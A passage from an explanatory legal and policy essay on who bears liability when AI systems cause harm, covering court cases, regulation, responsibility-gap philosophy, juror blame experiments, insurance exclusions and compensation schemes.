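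Delta sued in Georgia that October. CrowdStrike argued that the airline was trying to turn a contract dispute into negligence and similar claims, which Georgia law generally does not allow for purely financial loss. But Georgia courts make an exception when the defendant has also broken a duty independent of the contract, such as the duty not to enter someone's computer without permission. They also generally don't let a contract limit liability for gross negligence, which means failing to take even the care that a careless person with common sense would take.

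In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let most of the lawsuit continue, including claims for gross negligence and computer trespass (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025; AirlineGeeks, *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*). She relied on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on one computer. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). The case could then move to the exchange of evidence, but no court is known to have decided whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or whether the cap applies.

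The wholesaler could make the same argument, under a similar law, if its supplier released the agent's change without any human review, AI review or test. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a review by the best AI model cost about $3, so the supplier would find it hard to excuse having no check at all. But a supplier that ran an AI review and some tests would probably have taken at least slight care, even if both missed the bug. AI review may therefore help the supplier keep its liability cap as well as protect its customers.

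United Airlines' cyber insurer told an Illinois court that third parties had already fully compensated United for its losses from the CrowdStrike outage, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Delta passengers have also sued Delta over refunds.

### The submitter's name and the manufacturer's duty

Open-source projects and European regulators each have ways to keep someone responsible for code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The project behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, lets contributors use AI, but only a person can add the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs. The line certifies the right to submit the code. The person who adds it must also review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it.

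This rule gives the maintainers someone to question, and they can refuse that person's later contributions. But it does not provide compensation for losses, because the kernel's licence disclaims liability as far as the law allows.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the duty on the manufacturer of the finished product instead. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including cloud functions that a product needs in order to work, but generally not services that run entirely in the cloud. The manufacturer must assess security risks, take care when using other people's components, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. It must also carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. The Act does not require a person to do these reviews, so the manufacturer may use AI but remains responsible for the result.

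The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product or that a severe security incident has affected it. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Breaking the Act's main duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

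The two approaches can work together. If an AI-assisted contribution to the Linux kernel ends up in a home router, the volunteer who signed it answers to the kernel's maintainers, and the company that sells the router answers to the regulator. The Act does not make volunteers responsible for products they don't control. This division is sensible because the company earns money from the router and can test the whole device.

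The wholesaler would gain little from either approach. Its order system runs in the cloud, so the Act probably does not cover it, and a fine would go to the state. The wholesaler would benefit most from a clause in its own contract that requires a named person to approve each significant change, gives the wholesaler access to the approval records, and sets a higher liability cap for losses from changes nobody approved.

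## Whether responsibility gets lost: blame, proof and payment

The wholesaler and the woman whose address was posted online may both go without compensation, but people in their position had little protection before anyone automated the work. A responsibility gap that AI itself creates would be more serious, because it would appear even where the law has always imposed a duty of care, as in triage. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether such gaps exist.

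### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes four obstacles to holding people accountable for harm involving computers, none of which depends on machine learning. The first is the problem of "many hands": when many people each contribute a little to a disaster, it may be hard to find anyone who did enough to deserve the blame. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed to the accidents. The other three obstacles are that people tend to treat bugs as inevitable, that they tend to blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

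Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the actions of learning machines. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does, he reasoned, only if that person knew enough about its behaviour and could control it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine has this control because it fixes the rules the machine follows. A learning machine changes its own rules with experience, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, and nobody has enough control over some of its actions.

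The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that blame would fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the human closest to an automated system can protect the system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. People often cite the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car struck in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but not Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Although the driver took the blame, Uber paid a settlement to members of Herzberg's family soon after her death.

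### The reply that somebody is always responsible

The philosopher Daniel Tigard replied to Matthias in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argued that holding someone responsible can take different forms, including asking for reasons, criticising, correcting and imposing penalties. People can still do some of these when a machine behaves unexpectedly, even if nobody meets every condition for full moral blame. Lawyers point out that there is nearly always a person or company behind an AI product for the law to hold responsible.

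*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) develops this reply by tracing the human choices behind a model's output. People choose what training rewards and select the data, a company decides where to deploy the product and with what safeguards, a user writes the prompt, and somebody has to watch for harm afterwards. The more specifically a party intended or could foresee the harmful output, the greater its responsibility.

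Hilbert answers Matthias with an analogy. The maker of a fair die doesn't choose which number comes up, but it chooses to make a six-sided die. If a rare run of numbers would injure somebody, the maker can foresee that this will eventually happen. Similarly, the developer of the clinic's triage product can't predict which caller will receive bad advice, but it can measure how often callers do and decide whether to sell the product anyway.

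This is a good answer to Matthias, because the law has never required control over each harmful act. Employers are liable for employees' mistakes even when they could not have predicted them. But finding the person who made a choice doesn't show that the choice was wrong. In the earlier example, the product told 50 of 1,000 callers with heart attacks to stay home, and a competent nurse would have missed 40 of them too. Hilbert's method would trace those 40 errors to a developer who might still have done nothing wrong. Those patients would have had no claim against a nurse either, so this isn't a responsibility gap. Hilbert also wrongly describes the company in *Mobley* as already held liable, when Judge Lin has only let the claims proceed.

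Other papers from 2026 disagree about how much tracing can achieve. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, agrees that a model's judgment comes from the people who wrote its data, ranked its answers and set its rules. But Singhal argues that when a company says a model has "gone rogue", its explanation leaves those people out. This reverses Elish's image, because the machine becomes the crumple zone that protects the humans. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think tracing often fails because a user and an adaptive AI system shape each other's contributions until no one can separate them. They would replace difficult inquiries into causation with strict liability for businesses or compensation schemes that do not require proof of fault.

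The lawyers' reply clearly fails in one case. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They suggest that a court could seize the agent's money, just as maritime law lets a court seize and sell a ship to pay for the damage it caused, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The clinic case doesn't need this remedy, because the clinic and both developers are companies with known addresses.

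In the clinic's case, then, there is always somebody to sue. Responsibility can still get lost if jurors blame the wrong party, the patient can't prove what went wrong, or the company at fault can't pay.

### Where jurors put the blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to the blame people assign to an AI system when they can no longer blame it. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that supplied it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

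In the first round, 36% of the participants whose answers passed the researchers' checks gave the AI some of the blame in at least one case. They did so far more often in the manuscript and data cases, which the researchers wrote so that the supplier helped cause the harm. How much participants thought of AI as having a mind was a poor predictor of whether they blamed it.

The researchers measured where this blame went in two ways, which gave very different results.

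- They first assumed that the AI company should take over all of the AI's share, as an employer does for an employee. By this measure, some of the blame moved to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgments, or 73%.
- They then assumed that everyone's share should grow in proportion, as often happens when one of several defendants is bankrupt. The victim or the user received more than that in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. Two judgments had to be left out because they had put all the blame on the AI.

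Three participants' answers on the manuscript case show the difference. In that case, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. All three participants first assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. The table applies their second answers to a loss of $100,000, assuming that the author's compensation falls by her own share of the fault. The last column also assumes that each defendant owes only its own share.

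| Where the AI's 15% went | Author | AI company | Editor | Author's compensation | What she collects if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the AI company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| To everyone in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| To the author and the editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The third participant more than doubled the author's share and reduced the AI company's, although the facts had not changed. The author therefore received $15,000 less than in the first row, or $25,000 less if the editor couldn't pay. A few American states still follow an older rule that bars victims from recovering damages if they were at all at fault, so in those states she would receive nothing in any of the three cases.

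The 73% figure probably overstates the problem, since it counts participants who merely kept everyone's shares in proportion. The 27% figure is better evidence that people shift blame onto victims and users. By that measure, blame moved to the victim in 13 of the 95 judgments. Real juries may behave differently, because they deliberate together and never receive a verdict form with a line for the AI. Every participant in the experiment was first given the option of blaming the AI, so Nguyen and colleagues could not compare them with people who never had it.

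Experiments about doctors show a different kind of misplaced blame. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the abnormality was bleeding in the brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, half did when an AI product had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

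When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, half the participants sided with the patient against the radiologist. That share fell to a third when participants were told how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal. A radiologist's lawyer therefore needs the product's error rates, which the maker may hold.

The order in which the radiologist worked also affected blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment by some of the same researchers, with 282 participants. The AI had correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist had wrongly overruled it. Nearly 75% of participants found that she had breached the duty of care if she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. Reading a scan first without help may also be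 good practice, but here it changed the verdict even though the patient's injury was the same. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

Doctors who follow AI advice seem to face less risk of malpractice liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Participants read about a doctor who accepted or rejected the chemotherapy dose an AI product recommended. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated a doctor who accepted it 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness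 and one who rejected it 4.74. German doctors rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting it similarly.

In all three groups, doctors lost little by agreeing with the AI. A nurse who wrongly overrules a triage product can expect harsher treatment than one who wrongly approves its advice, so approving is safer for her. But the experiments put only the doctor on trial, so they don't show how much blame participants would have placed on a hospital or a maker if the verdict form had listed one.

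Clinicians already expect to take the blame. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of how to design AI tools for physicians, a doctor uses the title phrase to describe the liability of whoever signs a prescription. Contracts can reinforce that expectation. Anthropic's policy, for example, makes the reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the result. If the nurse has 14 seconds a call, such a clause comes close to making the nurse what Elish calls a crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

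### What the injured person can prove

The best evidence about a product's mistakes often comes from the maker's own tests, and *Mobley v. Workday* shows how a maker can keep those tests secret. The applicants asked for the data, code and results from Workday's tests for bias in its software. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand them over, holding that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered all of it.

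The applicants had argued that privilege protects what people tell their lawyers, not facts, and that engineers' code does not become legal advice just because a lawyer is in charge. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Beeler accepted the general rule but relied on how Workday had organised the tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were meant to obtain legal advice, and Workday had not sent the results to any regulator. The choice of what to test and compare could therefore reveal the lawyers' thinking. Privilege did not cover the raw data about applicants.

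Workday had also told the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tested for bias. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the statement did not waive the privilege, because Workday had only mentioned that the tests existed, and only outside the lawsuit. If Workday argues in court that the tests found no bias, it may well have to produce them. Judge Lin upheld the order on 24 June.

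The raw data is also hard to get because Workday's contracts make each employer the owner of its applicants' data. Beeler therefore held that Workday did not control the data and could not be ordered to produce it. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that the applicants can still demand it from the employers. But Maatman and colleagues report that some of the companies that received such demands told the applicants to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work this out.

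In its motion to break up the age collective, Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in it, according to Bot Mutiny. The AI may not have scored many of them, since each employer decides which features to switch on, but the records that would settle this are spread across hundreds of employers. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, advises employers to record which AI features they used, what criteria they set and why. Without those records, nobody can tell a rejection by Workday's software from one that followed the employer's own rule.

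Beeler did order Workday to give the applicants the reports on its own workforce that it files with federal agencies, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. Those reports could show that Workday knew about differences between groups. They are a poor substitute for tests of the software, because the makeup of a workforce also depends on who applied and whom managers chose.

The order gives companies a reason to run their most revealing safety tests through lawyers. Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, recommends planning such tests that way from the start. The privilege has some merit, since a company that had to show every test to its opponents might stop looking for problems. But it protects Workday's tests only because they served no business or regulatory purpose. If the law requires a maker to test its product and report the results, the maker will find it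 much harder to call those results legal advice. A duty to test would therefore give injured people, as well as regulators, evidence they can use.

**Logs.** The clinic's patient needs a record of what she said, what the product answered, which model version was running and what instructions the clinic had given it. California's rules on telephone medical advice require records of the advice, but most uses of AI have no similar rule. Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey did not log or audit what their coding agents did.

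**Opacity.** A complete log shows what happened but may not show why. Suppose the patient's expert gives the product the same words 1,000 times, and it tells her to stay at home 300 times and sends her to hospital the other 700. Nobody could say which part of the model produced the bad answers, so she would struggle to show what a careful engineer should have done differently. She would still have strong evidence that the product was unsafe for callers like her. Opacity is therefore a bigger obstacle to a negligence claim than to a product liability claim. It becomes an obstacle to both if the model developer has withdrawn that version of the model, because no one can then run this test.

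Hilbert would presume that a product was defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm and let the company prove otherwise, much as the European directive does in technically complex cases. In the United States, the patient usually has to plead the right legal theory and find experts to support it, which Alicia Sampson failed to do against HeartWise.

**Causation.** Some patients would lose their claims even with perfect records. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a family doctor negligently told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of surviving disease-free for ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. If the triage product delays treatment for 100 patients and cuts each one's chance of recovery from 42% to 25%, about 17 of them will fail to recover because of the delay,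 but none can prove that she is one of the 17. This problem is older than AI, but one doctor's mistake affects a few patients, while a fault in a widely used product can reduce the chances of thousands without giving any of them a claim.

### Whether anybody pays

Few AI cases have ended with a court ordering someone to pay. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford found 51 American court decisions about physical injuries linked to software, but few involved AI. Hilbert notes that dozens of people have since sued over suicides and psychotic breakdowns that they link to chatbots. Even so, Jake Moffatt's C$812.02 from Air Canada remains one of the few final awards to a person harmed by a chatbot's mistake.

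Few cases reach judgment, but some claimants still get paid. Most malpractice claims end in private settlements, and Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia and several other families at the same time. The families did not publish the terms. Such settlements compensate people without deciding who was at fault, so the next claimant has to argue the same points again.

A clinic or a start-up can usually pay a large award only if it has insurance, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader "absolute" AI exclusion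 for several kinds of policy, including cover for professional mistakes. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because customers who use the same model can all make claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 400 clinics, and each has a 1% chance in any year of a €1 million claim. The insurer expects four claims a year. If the clinics' mistakes are independent, the chance of more than ten claims in a year is about 0.3%. But if all the clinics use the same model and a faulty update affects them at once, the insurer may have 99 years without a claim and one year with 400. The average cost is still €4 million a year, but the insurer needs €400 million available for the bad year. Singhal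 makes the same point about safety: copies of a model share its defects, so they can't check one another as different people can.

Exclusions are optional, and a clinic's medical malpractice policy is separate from its general liability policy. Cover for AI failures is also available. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling it in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. But a patient can't check her clinic's policy before she rings, and a clinic may discover an exclusion only after a claim. Utah avoids this problem by requiring insurance for its pilot programs.

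**Bankruptcy.** Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of children who used its chatbots. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which still needed court approval. The service will keep running.

A bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company. Lenders with security over its assets are paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what is left with suppliers and other creditors. If $20 million remained to pay $200 million of claims, a family owed $5 million would receive $500,000. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale can often take the business free of claims that arose before the sale. The product may then continue under a new owner while the people it injured share the proceeds. In Character.AI's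 case, Garcia's claim against Google as a component maker also mattered because Google is not bankrupt.

### Repairs

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still raise any other defence, such as that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault.

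The California law changes less than its wording suggests, because courts had already shown little sympathy for companies that blamed their AI, as Air Canada found. The law may still help in front of a jury, since it stops a company's lawyer from encouraging jurors to blame the machine. But the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that this is not enough, because when people can't assign blame to the AI, some shift its share to the victim. The law still lets companies argue that the victim is to blame.

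The rules on employees suggest a better approach. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a Pennsylvania jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two and held the employer responsible for 64%. A legislature could tell courts to treat an AI system's conduct the same way, so that in the manuscript case the AI company would bear the AI's 15% and the author would receive $90,000. Such a law would have to say which company bears the AI's share when there are several. On a triage line, the best candidate is the company that agreed to do the nurse's job.

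**Joint and several liability** lets an injured person collect everything she is owed from any one of the parties at fault. That party can then seek contribution from the others. In the third row of the table, the author could collect $75,000 from the AI company instead of $30,000, even if the editor had no money. The European directive and English law take this approach, but Colorado's new statute generally does not.

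Nguyen and colleagues propose it for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. One objection is that sympathetic jurors would find a rich AI company slightly at fault just to make it pay. The researchers tested this by explaining rules of this kind to participants and showing them how each percentage of fault affected the payments. Ten of 258 judgments crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with three of 131 in the control group. A few looked deliberate. For example, one participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, while giving the same reasons as before. The overall effect was small, although a study of this size could have missed a moderate one.

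The more serious objection is that the rule is unfair, because a company that was 5% at fault may have to pay for everyone else's mistakes, which might put a small developer out of business. But someone has to bear the loss when one wrongdoer can't pay, and a careless company has a weaker claim to protection than the person it helped to injure. The rule doesn't help when blame shifts to the victim herself, or when every company at fault is bankrupt.

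California follows the rule only in part. Defendants there are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of the compensation for grief or suffering, which is most of the compensation when a child dies. But California courts hold companies in a defective product's chain of distribution jointly liable for all losses. Whether a chatbot is a product may therefore determine both whether the parents win and who pays them.

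**Pooled funds.** Hilbert suggests that AI companies could pay into a common fund, and points to American schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. A tax on each dose pays for the vaccine fund, and about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Mukherjee and Chang favour similar no-fault schemes. A fund would suit the *Gregg* example well, because it could pay all 100 patients for a reduced chance of recovery without identifying the 17.

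On the earlier figures, the triage product causes an average of 40 cents of harm per call, so a levy of 40 cents per call would cover the injuries but not administrative costs. If every maker paid the same levy, a careless maker would pay no more than a careful one and would have less reason to improve. The fund could charge each maker according to its record, but it would need the error rates and test results that makers now have reasons to keep to themselves.
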